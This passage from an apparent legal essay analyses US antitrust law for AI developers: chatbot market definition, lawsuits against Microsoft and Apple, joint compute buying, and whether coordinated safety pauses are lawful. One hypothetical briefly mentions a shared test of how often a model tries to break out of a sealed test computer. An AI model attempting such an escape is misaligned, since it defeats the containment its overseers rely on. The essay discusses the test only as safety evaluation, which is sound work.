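A plaintiff can prove harm directly, by showing that the agreement led to higher prices, lower output or worse quality. Otherwise, the plaintiff has to show that the defendant has market power, meaning it can profitably charge more than a competitive price, and offer some evidence that the agreement harms competition. For vertical agreements, *American Express* requires the plaintiff to define the market even when it proves harm directly. The majority reasoned that such an agreement usually can't harm competition unless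 the company imposing it has market power. Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting, argued that there was no need to infer harm from market shares when the plaintiff had already proved it.

To define a market, economists usually imagine that one company sells every product in it and ask whether that company would profit from raising prices by about 5 percent. If it would lose too many customers to profit, the proposed market is too narrow and has to include whatever those customers would buy instead.

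Suppose that all paid chatbot plans cost $20 a month and each costs $8 to provide. With 100 subscribers, the imaginary monopolist earns $1,200. At $21 it earns $13 on each subscriber, so it needs at least 93 of them to do better. If s is the price increase and m the profit margin, both as fractions of the original price, the largest share of customers it can lose without losing money is

s/(s + m).

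Here that is 0.05/0.65, or 7.7 percent. If each plan costs $16 to provide, the monopolist can lose up to 20 percent. Paid chatbots are therefore more likely to count as a separate market when compute is expensive and margins are thin.

Free tiers make the market harder to define. Many people would switch to a free chatbot, perhaps the same company's, rather than pay $21, which suggests that free and paid plans belong in one market. But a 5 percent increase on a price of zero is still zero, so the economist has to ask about a drop in quality instead, such as slower answers or tighter limits. Companies that build software on a model probably form a separate market, since they can't use a $20 chatbot plan for that. They may also be able to run an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on rented chips.

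The test can also go wrong when prices are already too high. A monopolist's customers may be close to switching to a poor substitute, and an economist who starts from the current price will then wrongly include that substitute in the market. Critics have made this complaint since United States v. du Pont (1956), in which the Supreme Court decided that cellophane competed with wax paper and other wrappings. A plaintiff who says that an agreement has inflated chatbot prices for years should therefore insist on starting from a lower price.

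### The quick look

Sometimes the harm is so obvious that a court skips most of the first step and asks the defendant for its justification, which courts call a quick look. Its main source is FTC v. Indiana Federation of Dentists (1986). A group of dentists agreed not to send patients' x-rays to insurers, who wanted to see them before paying for treatment. The Supreme Court did not apply the per se rule or require a detailed study of the market. The dentists had jointly withheld something their customers wanted, and in two Indiana towns where most dentists belonged to the group, insurers had been unable to get it.

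The Court limited the quick look in California Dental Association v. FTC (1999). About three-quarters of the state's dentists belonged to the association. Its rules against misleading ads in practice stopped members from advertising across-the-board discounts or the quality of their work. Writing for a five-justice majority, Justice Souter said a quick look is proper only when "an observer with even a rudimentary understanding of economics" could see the harm. He reasoned that patients cannot easily judge dental work, so limits on vague claims might help them choose. Breyer also dissented here, because he thought rules against advertising low prices were plainly harmful.

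Developers could make either kind of agreement. If four of them agreed not to tell corporate customers which model had answered each question, they would be withholding information that customers want and could use to check their bills. A court might well apply quick-look review. If they agreed not to advertise a plan as "unlimited" without disclosing its limits, their agreement would be closer to the California dentists', and a court would want evidence of its effects.

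### Bryant v. Microsoft

On October 13, 2025, Samuel Bryant and ten other current and former ChatGPT subscribers sued Microsoft, but not OpenAI, in the federal court for the Northern District of California. Their *Class Action Complaint* (2025) concerns a clause that required OpenAI to buy all of its compute from Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. Microsoft had described itself in its annual report for 2024 as OpenAI's "exclusive cloud provider", so the plaintiffs did not have to infer an agreement from circumstantial evidence.

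The plaintiffs allege that Microsoft used the clause to ration compute to OpenAI while it prepared its own chatbot, Copilot. They say ChatGPT became slow, and OpenAI held back new features and charged software developers far too much per token. When the Chinese company DeepSeek set off a price war in early 2025, OpenAI's prices per token were allegedly 100 to 200 times those of competitors. In June 2025, Microsoft let OpenAI buy compute from Google, and OpenAI's token prices fell by as much as 80 percent. The plaintiffs call this a "powerful natural experiment". They sought triple damages for the period from November 30, 2022 to February 1, 2025, and a court order that, according to Mealey's *Microsoft Accused Of Harming Competition With OpenAI Partnership* (2025), included the "divestiture or segregation" of Microsoft's generative AI business.

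The price drop is the right kind of evidence for the first step, since it compares the same product with and without the restraint. But one problem is that the plaintiffs bought subscriptions, not tokens. By their own account, subscribers paid $20 a month in 2023 and still paid $20 or a cent less in October 2025, months after the restraint eased. Their loss must therefore be in quality, a real loss but one much harder to measure than an 80 percent price cut.

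The price cut also has other possible causes. OpenAI credited more efficient software for running o3, the reasoning model whose price it cut, and DeepSeek had put pressure on prices for months. The comparison with DeepSeek proves even less, because Anthropic had no such clause with Microsoft and also charged several times DeepSeek's prices. A better comparison would be with what OpenAI would have done in 2023 if it had been free to buy elsewhere. Cloud companies everywhere were short of chips that year, and if none had capacity to sell, the clause did little harm then.

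The damages period also matches the subscription dates poorly. ChatGPT Plus went on sale in February 2023, so nobody could have overpaid for it in the first two months of the period. One of the 11 plaintiffs first subscribed in April 2025, after the period ended.

If the plaintiffs had nevertheless proved harm, Microsoft could have argued at the second step that exclusivity made the partnership possible. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and built specialized supercomputers for it. A supplier might not build those without some assurance that the customer will stay. According to PYMNTS, Microsoft said in response to the lawsuit that the partnership "promotes competition, innovation, and responsible AI development". The first two are procompetitive justifications if Microsoft can support them with evidence. It has a fair case, since the partnership produced the product that the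 plaintiffs were paying for.

The plaintiffs would have had a strong answer at the third step. Microsoft could have protected its investment by requiring OpenAI to buy a minimum amount of compute, while leaving it free to buy more from others. In January 2025, the companies replaced exclusivity on new capacity with a right of first refusal, which let Microsoft match a rival's offer. That October, two weeks after the plaintiffs sued, Microsoft gave up this right too, and OpenAI committed to buying another $250 billion of Azure services. Microsoft would reply that OpenAI was a much safer customer by then than in 2019, when it had hardly any revenue. That reply seems right for the first few years but less convincing for 2024.

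The length of the restraint would also have mattered. The plaintiffs allege that the partnership was to end when OpenAI reached artificial general intelligence, which the contract defined as being able to make $100 billion in profits. OpenAI expected about $3.7 billion in sales in 2024, so the restraint could have lasted a long time.

The case did not get that far. In December 2025, Microsoft moved to dismiss the suit as devoid of fact and economic sense (Riley, 2025, *Microsoft Seeks To Exit ChatGPT Users' OpenAI Antitrust Suit*). At a hearing in April 2026, it argued that the subscribers' injury was indirect and speculative (Miller, 2026, *Microsoft wants ChatGPT subscribers' US claims sent to arbitration or dismissed*). Judge Casey Pitts dismissed the antitrust claim in September 2026 but refused to send the dispute to arbitration. The subscribers had also sued under state law, and Law360's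 *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed* describes the suit as trimmed rather than ended.

Microsoft's word "indirect" points to a serious problem for the subscribers. If they are complaining that Microsoft charged OpenAI too much for compute, they are indirect buyers, who generally cannot recover damages under federal law. They tried to avoid this by alleging that the agreement limited how much OpenAI itself could sell, which would make them direct buyers from a party to the agreement.

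The arbitration ruling is encouraging for the plaintiffs in *Buist*, which is in the same federal district. Microsoft was trying to use OpenAI's arbitration clause, and Anthropic, Google and SpaceXAI might try the same in *Buist*. But one trial judge's ruling does not bind another, and the *Buist* plaintiffs have also sued OpenAI itself.

### When the supplier is also a rival

Copilot competes with ChatGPT, so the *Bryant* plaintiffs have a point when they repeatedly call Microsoft a "horizontal competitor" of OpenAI. But the per se rule usually doesn't apply to a supply contract just because the parties compete in other markets. In *Krehl v. Baskin-Robbins* (1982), the Ninth Circuit applied the rule of reason to an ice-cream company's division of territories, even though the company made ice cream itself in some areas and licensed others to make it elsewhere.

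A company that only sells compute wants its customers to grow, but one that also sells its own chatbot may gain by withholding compute from a customer that competes with it. Suppose a cloud company earns $4 a month on the compute behind each of a customer's subscriptions and $12 a month on each subscriber to its own chatbot. If it withholds compute and the customer loses 100 subscribers, the cloud company gives up $400 a month. It gains $12 a month for each one who moves to its own chatbot, so it profits if at least 34 of the 100 do.

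An investment in the customer weakens this motive. If the cloud company also receives a fifth of the customer's $20 price, it loses $8 for each lost subscriber, and at least 67 have to move. That makes Microsoft's remark about economic sense more plausible, since Microsoft had a large stake in OpenAI's success. A chip shortage strengthens the motive, because the cloud company can sell the withheld compute to somebody else and loses almost nothing. But a shortage also gives it an innocent reason to ration compute.

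A horizontal promise inside a supply contract needs separate analysis. According to a court order in *Crowder et al v. LinkedIn Corp*, the plaintiffs alleged that LinkedIn and Facebook had agreed to keep Facebook out of professional social networking. If Microsoft had supplied compute on the condition that OpenAI never sell an assistant for office work, a court might well treat that promise as a division of markets. Microsoft would have to show that the promise was ancillary to the supply contract.

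### An exclusive deal that shuts out rivals

In August 2025, X Corp. and xAI, the forerunner of SpaceXAI, sued Apple and OpenAI in a federal court in Texas. Apple had made ChatGPT the only chatbot built into the iPhone's operating system, so only OpenAI received the questions that Apple's assistant, Siri, passed on. The plaintiffs alleged that Apple had 65 percent of the US smartphone market and OpenAI had 80 percent of the market for generative AI chatbots, according to JURIST's *X targets Apple and OpenAI in antitrust lawsuit*. They also accused Apple of pushing xAI's chatbot, Grok, down its app store rankings.

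In *Bryant*, exclusivity allegedly hurt OpenAI and so its customers, while here it allegedly helped OpenAI by keeping its rivals away from iPhone users. Courts judge claims that a deal shuts out rivals mainly by how much of the market it closes to them. In *Tampa Electric v. Nashville Coal* (1961), the Supreme Court upheld a 20-year contract in which a power company promised to buy all the coal for one plant from one supplier, because the contract covered less than 1 percent of the relevant coal market. The appeals court in *United States v. Microsoft* (2001), which the xAI plaintiffs rely on, said that a deal must usually close off roughly 40 or 50 percent of the market to violate Section 1.

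Apple's 65 percent is above that, but it overstates how much chatbot use the deal closes off, because iPhone owners can still download and use Grok. If a tenth of their chatbot questions go through Siri, the deal closes off only 6.5 percent of chatbot use on smartphones. The plaintiffs' best reply is that most people stick with whatever their phone offers, and that the questions sent through Siri are valuable because developers can use them to improve their models. To prove antitrust injury, xAI also has to show that it lost users because the deal reduced competition, rather than because people preferred ChatGPT.

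Judge Mark Pittman nevertheless refused to dismiss the case in late 2025. His brief order, which 9to5Mac reproduced, left the factual disputes for later. *Musk turns to antitrust claims over OpenAI-Microsoft alliance after charity loss* (Swift and Wilts, 2026) reported that the companies were still litigating in July 2026, when a California judge issued an order that could also lead to a hearing on Musk's separate antitrust claims about OpenAI and Microsoft.

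### Buying compute together

Developers could also deal with a shortage of compute by buying it jointly. The law on joint buying comes partly from Mandeville Island Farms v. American Crystal Sugar (1948), in which three refiners in northern California agreed to pay farmers for sugar beets by one formula, based on the average of all three refiners' returns. Beets are heavy and spoil quickly, so the farmers had nobody else to sell to. The Supreme Court held that the agreement was illegal even though its victims were sellers, because the Sherman Act protects sellers as well as consumers.

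Yet many businesses lawfully buy together. The Court said in *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* that purchasing cooperatives usually make their members more efficient, for example by letting small shops order in bulk. Both a cooperative and a buyers' cartel lower the price that members pay, so a low price doesn't distinguish them, and the quantity that members buy is better evidence.

Suppose that chip owners will rent out Q million chips at an hourly price of 2 + 0.5Q dollars, because each additional chip costs more to supply. The last chip rented is worth 8 − 0.5Q dollars an hour to developers. If the developers compete, they rent 6 million chips at $5. If they form a cartel and act as a single buyer, renting one more chip costs them 2 + Q dollars an hour, because it raises the price of all the others. They stop at 4 million chips and pay $4. Suppose instead that the developers place one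 large joint order, which saves the owners $1 an hour per chip, and do not hold back their purchases. They then rent 7 million chips at $4.50. The price is lower than under competition in both cases, but the cartel leaves the developers with fewer chips and their customers with less AI.

A court would apply the per se rule if developers agreed on a maximum price for chips and then bought separately. They could not defend this by saying that Nvidia is powerful too, or that they would pass the savings on to subscribers. If they placed a real joint order that saved money on shipping or installation, the rule of reason would apply. Their case would be stronger if each could still buy as many chips as it liked outside the group.

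The antitrust agencies used to say that they would not normally challenge hospitals' joint purchasing if the group bought less than 35 percent of all sales of the product and the joint purchases cost less than 20 percent of each member's revenue. The agencies withdrew this guidance in 2023, but its reasoning still makes sense. A small group cannot push the price down by buying less, and members that share only a small part of their costs cannot easily predict each other's prices. Compute would far exceed the 20 percent limit. Anthropic spent the equivalent of 48 percent of its revenue on compute in the second quarter of 2026, so developers that bought all their compute together would know about half of each other's costs.

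### Dividing scarce chips and sites

If chips are scarce and Nvidia alone decides to give one developer 60 percent of a new batch and another 40 percent, the developers have made no agreement with each other. If the developers instead agree on those shares and each orders only its own, they are dividing a supply they would otherwise compete for, and the per se rule would very likely apply. They might argue that the division avoids a wasteful bidding war, but bidding is how buyers compete, and it gives the chipmaker a reason to make more chips.

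The same reasoning applies to data-center sites. Few places have enough land, water and electricity, and perhaps only three or four developers will want a given site. They could agree that one will take a site in Ohio and another a site in Texas, without bidding against each other. The Ohio landowner, like the beet farmers, would then be selling to buyers who had agreed not to compete. In United States v. Joyce (2018), the Ninth Circuit upheld the conviction of a real-estate investor who had joined such an agreement at foreclosure auctions near San Francisco, and held that bid rigging is illegal per se.

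The rule of reason applies if the developers build something together. For example, two developers might share a site because neither can afford a power plant alone, and each might take half the capacity. They have to divide the capacity, and together they may end up with more compute than they would have had separately. If each also promised not to build anywhere else in the state, they would have to show that the promise was necessary for the project.

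A joint project can still violate Section 1 under the rule of reason. American Airlines and JetBlue formed an alliance in which they coordinated their flights in Boston and New York and shared the revenue. The federal appeals court in Boston applied the rule of reason and upheld a ruling against them. The trial judge had found that the alliance reduced output and offered no benefits that the airlines couldn't have achieved otherwise. Business Law Today's *Recent Developments in Antitrust Litigation 2025* explains that the appeals court also rejected the argument that plaintiffs can prove harm only with empirical evidence on prices or output. If two developers had each planned a data center but built only one to share, a court would probably ask why they didn't build the other.

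## Agreements to slow development or delay release

A price floor is plainly illegal per se, but no US court has yet classified a pause agreement. The argument for condemning one outright is short:

1. The developers compete with each other.
2. If they agree to develop models more slowly or release them later, they agree to limit output.
3. The limit does not serve any wider joint product.
4. Competitors who agree on such a limit break the law, whatever their reasons.

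If all four premises are true, the developers lose without a chance to justify the agreement. The first is hard to deny for companies that sell rival chatbots, but each of the other three is open to some doubt.

### The rule on output, and its exception

The case usually cited for the fourth premise is NCAA v. Board of Regents (1984). The NCAA's television plan for college football capped how often each team could appear, and the NCAA threatened to punish colleges that sold their games separately. The universities of Oklahoma and Georgia sued, and the trial judge found that the plan put "an artificial limit" on televised football.

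The U.S. Supreme Court did not apply its usual per se rule against output limits, because colleges can't play football against each other without agreeing on rules. In such an industry, some restraints are "essential if the product is to be available at all". The Court still struck down the NCAA's plan, by seven votes to two. It did not need a detailed study of the market, because the NCAA had no good justification for limiting output.

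This exception does not apply to a plain agreement to wait, because a developer can build and sell a model without its rivals' help. Even if the exception did apply, developers could still lose, as the NCAA did after escaping the per se rule.

Felstead isn't quite right to read the opinion as recognizing another exception, for arrangements that judges have little experience with. The Court said its decision was not based on inexperience, although it accepted in a footnote that inexperience is a reason not to extend the per se rule. Developers who want to argue that a pause agreement is too new to condemn outright would do better to cite *Leegin*, the 2007 case about handbag prices.

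### Whether slower research is less output

The second premise is weakest for the compute cap, under which developers limit how much compute each may use to train a single model. Suppose a developer uses 60 percent of its chips for training and 40 percent to serve customers. If the cap reduces training to 40 percent, the developer can use the other 60 percent to serve customers, who then get 50 percent more tokens, an increase in output in the literal sense.

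A plaintiff would answer that customers want better models as well as more tokens, and that antitrust law protects competition on quality and innovation. That is true, and it means a cap can cause harm that antitrust law recognizes, but not that a cap is one of the few kinds of agreement that courts condemn without examining their effects. The Mercatus Center, in a 2026 comment to the antitrust agencies, listed "the suppression of innovation" separately from output restriction. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) also separated slower progress from reduced competition on output, and treated both as harms to balance against the benefits of cooperation.

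Older cases about quality and timing support different conclusions. In National Macaroni Manufacturers v. FTC (1965), a poor harvest had made durum wheat, the best wheat for pasta, scarce and expensive. Macaroni makers agreed to use a blend of half durum and half cheaper wheat. The federal appeals court in Chicago treated this limit on quality as price fixing because its purpose was to hold down the price of durum. A compute cap could be treated the same way. If developers adopted it partly to make chips cheaper, they would be a buyers' cartel, and a chipmaker could sue them.

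A group of Detroit car dealers agreed to close their showrooms on Saturdays and some evenings. In 1992, the federal appeals court in Cincinnati did not apply the per se rule to the agreement, but it accepted the FTC's view that opening hours are a way to compete and that the agreement was unreasonable.

The joint delay of finished models is much closer to an ordinary output limit. A customer who wants a delayed model can't buy it from anyone for six months, whereas a Detroit shopper could come back on Monday. The developer cannot defend the delay by saying it is selling more of something else, because the older model is the product customers were hoping to replace.

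The alleged agreement in *Buist* is further from the usual pattern because it sets no quantity or date. According to Huamani, the plaintiffs argue that slower progress "has an anticompetitive effect on consumers". They may well have to prove that effect.

### The carmakers who held back pollution controls

The closest precedent is a case the Justice Department brought in January 1969 against General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association. The department accused them of cooperating since 1953 to slow work on cleaner cars. The government had encouraged carmakers to collaborate on that work.

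TIME's *Autos cooperation or conspiracy* describes the main example, a $5 to $10 device that fed unburned gasoline from the crankcase back into the engine. All cars had it from the 1963 models on, but the Justice Department alleged that the companies could have installed it a year earlier and had agreed to wait. It also alleged that executives falsely called it "technologically impossible" to put new exhaust controls on all 1966 models, and changed their position only after outside companies developed similar devices. The carmakers denied all the allegations. Chrysler said that such charges would discourage the joint work on pollution that the government wanted.

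The Justice Department alleged that competitors had a crankcase device ready and agreed on when to introduce it, which is almost exactly a joint delay. It treated this agreement as a violation of Section 1 without alleging that anyone had fixed the price of cars.

After eight months of negotiation, the two sides agreed before trial to a consent decree, a settlement that a judge enters as a court order. States, cities and private plaintiffs objected because they wanted a trial. They could have used a judgment against the carmakers in their own suits for triple damages. Judge Curtis approved the settlement over their objections in *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n* (1970). He noted that a grand jury had investigated for 18 months without indicting anyone, that the government's case depended on a "novel and unadjudicated theory", and that the government might lose. The Supreme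 Court affirmed his ruling.

The decree barred the companies from sharing confidential information about emission controls and from presenting a united front to regulators. The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Modified Final Judgment* (1982) narrowed the decree. It still banned agreements to delay installing the devices or otherwise "restrain individual decisions as to installation dates", but it allowed lawful joint research. The modified judgment was to expire after five years.

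A consent decree does not bind a later court, because no judge has decided whether the conduct was illegal. The carmakers admitted nothing, and their promises bound only themselves and those acting with them. Under the Clayton Act, plaintiffs also cannot use a decree of this kind as prima facie evidence. A plaintiff suing AI developers might point out that, according to the 1982 judgment, the complaint stated a valid claim under Section 1. But both sides had consented to that wording, so nobody had argued against it.

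The Ninth Circuit also left open whether the carmakers' joint delay had been illegal, in *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution* (Duniway, 1976). Twenty-two states and several cities and counties had sued over the same conduct, and eventually asked for an order making the carmakers fit pollution controls to old cars at little or no charge. Both sides agreed that the remedy was the only issue. The court refused the order because the plaintiffs had conceded that the companies were by then "competing like crazy", and an order to clean the air would not restore competition.

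European regulators went further in 2021, when the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. It was the Commission's first cartel decision based only on an agreement to limit technical development. The decision does not bind American courts, but a plaintiff would cite it.

The carmakers' case is good support for the claim that a joint delay can violate Section 1, but weak support for the claim that every joint delay is illegal per se. Its facts also differ in purpose, because the carmakers allegedly held back a device that protected the public from their cars, while AI developers who agreed to pause would be delaying their own product for the public's safety. This difference helps the developers only if a court is allowed to count safety in their favor.

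### The carmakers who dealt with California

In July 2019, Ford, Honda, BMW and Volkswagen reached a deal with California to meet its fuel economy and emissions targets, while President Trump was trying to relax the national rules. The Justice Department opened an antitrust investigation, which it closed in February 2020. PYMNTS's *DOJ drops antitrust probe of auto makers in CA emissions deal* reports that the department found no violation.

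The department had looked into whether the four carmakers had first agreed among themselves on the outlines of the deal. In a letter to Senator Sheldon Whitehouse, it said it was investigating a possible agreement between competitors, not agreements between individual carmakers and the state, and called this "a key distinction" (U.S. Department of Justice, 2020).

The alleged agreement in 1969 meant fewer pollution controls, while in 2019 the companies promised California cleaner cars than the federal government planned to require. The department's question, whether the companies agreed with each other or only with California, is still the right one to ask about AI. If California persuades four developers, one at a time, to hold new models for eight weeks of tests, it has four agreements and the developers may have none with each other. If the developers first settle on eight weeks among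 themselves and then take that figure to California, a plaintiff can allege a horizontal agreement, and the end of the carmakers' investigation would not protect the developers.

### Whether judges know enough to condemn a pause outright

Because *Leegin* reserves the per se rule for familiar types of restraint, the two sides would argue about how to describe the agreement. A plaintiff would call it an agreement among competitors not to sell a finished product, which is a familiar restraint. The developers would call it an agreement to suspend the release of a powerful AI model while they tested whether it could cause a catastrophe, and they would say that no judge has seen such a restraint.

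Both descriptions could be accurate. A court could reasonably choose between them by asking whether the unfamiliar part changes how the agreement works. If the delay lasts six months whether or not anyone runs a test, the plaintiff's description is better. If a model's release depends on a test result, a judge has to learn something about the test before predicting how the agreement will affect competition.

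In *Antitrust and AI's Threat to Humanity*, Hovenkamp (2026), a leading antitrust scholar, doubts that a naked agreement to restrain innovation would survive, though he allows that a "sufficiently powerful threat" might change a court's mind. He reasons that companies seeking profit will choose the most profitable amount of innovation, which will almost certainly be too little. This is a good reason to be suspicious of such agreements, but it would be more convincing if developers profited from all slowing down together. They might not, because each has already committed enormous sums to compute and needs new models to pay for it.

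Other scholars would let the developers try to justify their agreement. Singh (2026), in *Should the First Amendment Protect Prosocial Cartels?*, argues for the rule of reason when competitors coordinate for a mixture of commercial and social goals, as in an advertisers' boycott. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) collects answers from unnamed antitrust experts to a question about AI companies that agree to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. Most opposed a formal exemption but wanted guidance from the agencies. One thought the rule of reason could handle "legitimate cooperation", but that leaves open whether an agreement to slow down is legitimate cooperation or a naked restraint.

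A court would probably condemn an agreement to delay the release of finished models for a fixed period, either per se or after a quick look. It is more likely to apply the rule of reason to an agreement to cap compute, because the cap limits an input to research and judges have no experience with such limits. Neither prediction is certain enough for a company to rely on when it could owe triple damages.

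### A delay as part of joint testing

Developers could challenge the third premise by making the delay part of a real joint project. In *Competitor Collaborations in the Age of AI*, Naranjo, Satia and Pfeiffer (2026) use the doctrine of ancillary restraints to separate useful collaboration from unlawful coordination. The delay would qualify as an ancillary restraint only if it were reasonably necessary to the project.

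Four developers might set up a joint laboratory that tests each new model for eight weeks, and each might promise not to release a model while the laboratory is testing it. The testing would be a legitimate project, because customers want to know whether a model will leak their data or ignore their instructions. The promise would be plausibly linked to the testing, because a developer might refuse to hand over its model if its rivals could skip the tests and use those eight weeks to take its customers.

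A plaintiff would reply that the laboratory can test a model that is already on sale, as OpenAI and Anthropic did with each other's models in 2025. The developers have the stronger argument, since the testing is mainly meant to find flaws before customers encounter them. But this justifies a delay only for as long as the testing takes. If the laboratory finishes in three weeks and the model stays off the market for eight, the last five weeks of delay are not ancillary to the testing.

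A compute cap is much harder to defend as ancillary. The laboratory can test a large model as well as a small one, so it does not need the cap. The developers might argue that models above a certain size are too capable for existing tests. The cap would then be a substitute for testing, and they would have to defend it as a restraint in its own right.

Engineers, instead of companies, could adopt the restraint. *Antitrust-compliant AI industry self-regulation* argues that a professional association could forbid its members to build unsafe AI, and that courts might apply the rule of reason to this rule because they sometimes treat professional standards more leniently. The paper sets three conditions: a professional body must issue the rule, the rule must not directly affect price or output, and it must address a market failure, such as clients' inability to judge a professional's work. The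 condition on output would rule out a fixed delay or a cap. The paper claims only that the argument is plausible, and even that may overstate its strength at present, since AI engineers have no body comparable to the American Medical Association.

### Four designs for a coordinated pause

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed the most detailed scheme so far for pausing development in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). Under their scheme, developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model failed, its developer would stop training and deploying it, stop work on similar models, and not publish related research. The other developers would hear about the failure and do the same with their own similar models. Work would resume once the danger had been investigated and the models met agreed safety thresholds.

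The scheme comes in four versions, and Felstead argues that the legal risk depends on how much each version commits the developers to do.

In the first, pausing is voluntary. Nobody promises anything, so the legal risk is low, but Felstead thinks a voluntary pause would also accomplish little. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking all laboratories to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no laboratory paused.

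Voluntary pausing would be riskier if developers first endorsed the scheme together and then notified each other of every failure. Each notice would start to look like the letter in *Interstate Circuit*, a case about Texas cinemas, and a pause that followed would look like acceptance.

In the second version, the developers hire an outside evaluator and sign a contract promising to tell each other when a model fails and to stop certain work until it is safe to resume. Felstead thinks this carries a considerable risk of per se condemnation, because competitors would be agreeing to curtail research and supply. He may overstate the risk a little, because a contract that limits output only after a model fails a test is easier to defend than a fixed delay. The remaining risk would still justify concern from a company's lawyer.

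In the third version, each developer signs its own contract with the same auditor, promising to pause if its own model fails or if the auditor reports that another developer's model has failed. Felstead finds this more defensible, particularly if the tests are objective and leave the auditor no discretion. He adds that one developer's failure would still reduce another's output.

The commitment to pause when a rival's model fails can account for most of the delay. Suppose that four developers each test three models a year, that one model in five fails, and that each failure leads to an eight-week pause. A developer that pauses only for its own failures can expect 0.6 pauses a year, or about 5 weeks. If it also pauses for the others' failures, it can expect 2.4 pauses, or about 19 weeks if none overlap.

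Signing separate contracts with the auditor would probably not hide the agreement either. If each developer knows that the others have signed the same terms, and would not have signed alone, the auditor is the hub of a hub-and-spoke arrangement and the shared understanding is its rim. If the contracts don't require developers to stop when a rival's similar model fails a safety test, each developer has its own reason to sign, because nobody wants to release a model that has just failed. Dropping that requirement sharply reduces the legal risk, but also the coordination.

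In the fourth version, a law requires developers to pause. Felstead considers this the cleanest answer because a company that obeys a binding law has not conspired with its competitors.

### Why a credible pause is easy to prove

Each feature that Felstead thinks a pause needs would give a plaintiff different evidence. The commitment is the agreement itself. Notices of failed tests show that developers told each other about unreleased products. Inspection records show that each developer complied with the agreement, and a penalty clause shows that they intended to keep it.

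The penalties might have to be very large. If releasing eight weeks early is worth $100 million a week, a developer gains $800 million by cheating. A fine deters it only if

p × F ≥ G,

where p is the chance of getting caught, F the fine and G the gain. If the others would catch half of all cheating, the fine has to be at least $1.6 billion. With inspectors who would catch 80 percent, $1 billion is enough. A contract that makes a company pay its competitors $1 billion for selling a product too early is about the best exhibit an antitrust plaintiff could hope for.

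A written contract makes an agreement easier to prove, but that matters little to developers who intend to pause openly, because they would not deny having agreed. They need a court to apply the rule of reason, and precise terms can help persuade it to do so. A contract can show that a pause begins only after a failed test, covers only similar models, and ends when the danger is fixed. A vague understanding to "be careful for a while" is harder to prove, but it is also much harder to defend because a court can't tell it apart from a cartel. The problem is most serious for developers that want the assurance of a contract while claiming to have acted alone.

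### An eight-week delay, or only a shared test

Two versions of one plan show how much an agreement's design matters. In the first, four developers agree in writing to wait eight weeks before releasing any model trained with more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations. They say they will use the time for safety tests.

Because the agreement is in writing, the dispute would be over whether the per se rule applies, and the fixed period weakens the developers' case. A model must wait the full period whether it passes or fails every test, and a developer can comply without running any tests. The plaintiff would argue that the parties agreed only on a date. The 1982 judgment forbade the carmakers to make the same kind of agreement.

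The contract also makes it easier for subscribers to prove their loss, because it specifies the length of the delay. The most useful evidence would be each company's launch calendar, which would show when the model was ready. Emails about why the developers chose eight weeks would matter too. If an employee had written that eight weeks was long enough to sell out the old annual plans, that email would be very damaging to the developers.

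In the second version, the developers agree only on a test, which measures how often a model tries to break out of a sealed test computer. Each developer publishes its results, then decides alone whether and when to release a model that failed.

The developers are still making an agreement, but it concerns how to measure a product, not whether to sell it. Hovenkamp notes that courts generally judge honest standard-setting under the rule of reason, so the plaintiffs would have to prove that the developers have market power and that the test itself harms competition. That would be difficult because customers can compare the published results, which gives developers one more thing to compete on.

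The plaintiffs could instead try to prove a second, unwritten agreement to delay. They would then need plus factors, and what the developers did after a failure would matter most. Suppose all four models fail. If one developer fixes the problem and releases in two weeks, another releases with a warning, a third waits eleven weeks and the fourth abandons its model, it is hard to believe they had agreed to delay. If all four wait exactly eight weeks, a jury might infer an agreement, especially if one of the models needed only a minor repair. A complaint from one developer to another that had released early, such as "we thought you were going to hold", would be even better evidence.

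The shared test is legally safer, but it may do less for public safety, because a reckless developer can release a model that fails. The developers could prevent this by also agreeing not to release any model until it passes, but Felstead's analysis suggests that this would put them back at risk of per se condemnation. Hovenkamp, however, writes that members of a standards body may agree not to deploy a product that the body has found unsafe.

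Hovenkamp's view seems closer to how courts now treat standards, provided that the test is objective, newcomers can take it on equal terms, and a model can go on sale as soon as it passes. But his main example, a case about commercial refrigerators, concerned a standards body that refused to approve another company's design. Competitors who agree to withhold their own products are asking a court to go further. They would want records showing that the test came first, that people without sales targets wrote it, and that at least one developer's model passed and went on sale while the others were still waiting.

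## Whether safety can justify a restraint on competition

Even under the rule of reason, courts accept only procompetitive justifications for a restraint. In National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court refused to count public safety as one. Developers who agreed to hold back a dangerous model would have to overcome that decision to defend their agreement on safety grounds.

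### The engineers who would not bid

The Society had 69,000 members, about 12,000 of them consulting engineers who worked on projects such as bridges, office buildings and airports. Its code of ethics forbade them to quote a price that a client could compare with another engineer's. The client had to choose an engineer by background and reputation, and only then negotiate a fee. If the client insisted on comparing prices first, the engineer had to withdraw.

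The Society argued that price competition was dangerous. Careful design takes time and money, it said, so an engineer who won a job by bidding low would be tempted to skimp, and the public would get wasteful or unsafe structures. The argument was plausible. Engineers' fees were about 5 percent of construction costs, but their work determined at least half of those costs. On a $10 million bridge, cutting a $500,000 fee by a fifth through bidding would save $100,000, while a careless design that wasted 2 percent of the budget would lose $200,000.

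The trial judge never decided whether bidding had led to bad engineering, and the Supreme Court held that the question did not matter. Justice Stevens wrote that a defense cannot rest on "the assumption that competition itself is unreasonable". A defendant has to show that its restraint helps competition, even if it can prove that competition is harmful.

Stevens pointed out that the ban could improve safety only by keeping fees up, so the Society's defense confirmed that the ban harmed competition. Without a ban, a client who cares about quality can pay more for it, and an engineer can decide alone not to quote a price before understanding the job, but the ban imposed the Society's view on every client. Stevens also worried that a safety exception would reach too far. Cars, drugs, food and aircraft parts can all hurt people if companies make them badly, so exempting dangerous products "would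 be tantamount to a repeal of the statute".

Developers who agreed to delay their models might borrow another of the Society's arguments, that it had changed only the timing of competition because clients could still bargain after choosing an engineer. Stevens answered that one seller bargaining with one buyer is not competition between sellers. The argument is slightly stronger for a joint delay, because customers could choose among several new models once the delay ended, but they would have no new models to choose from until then.

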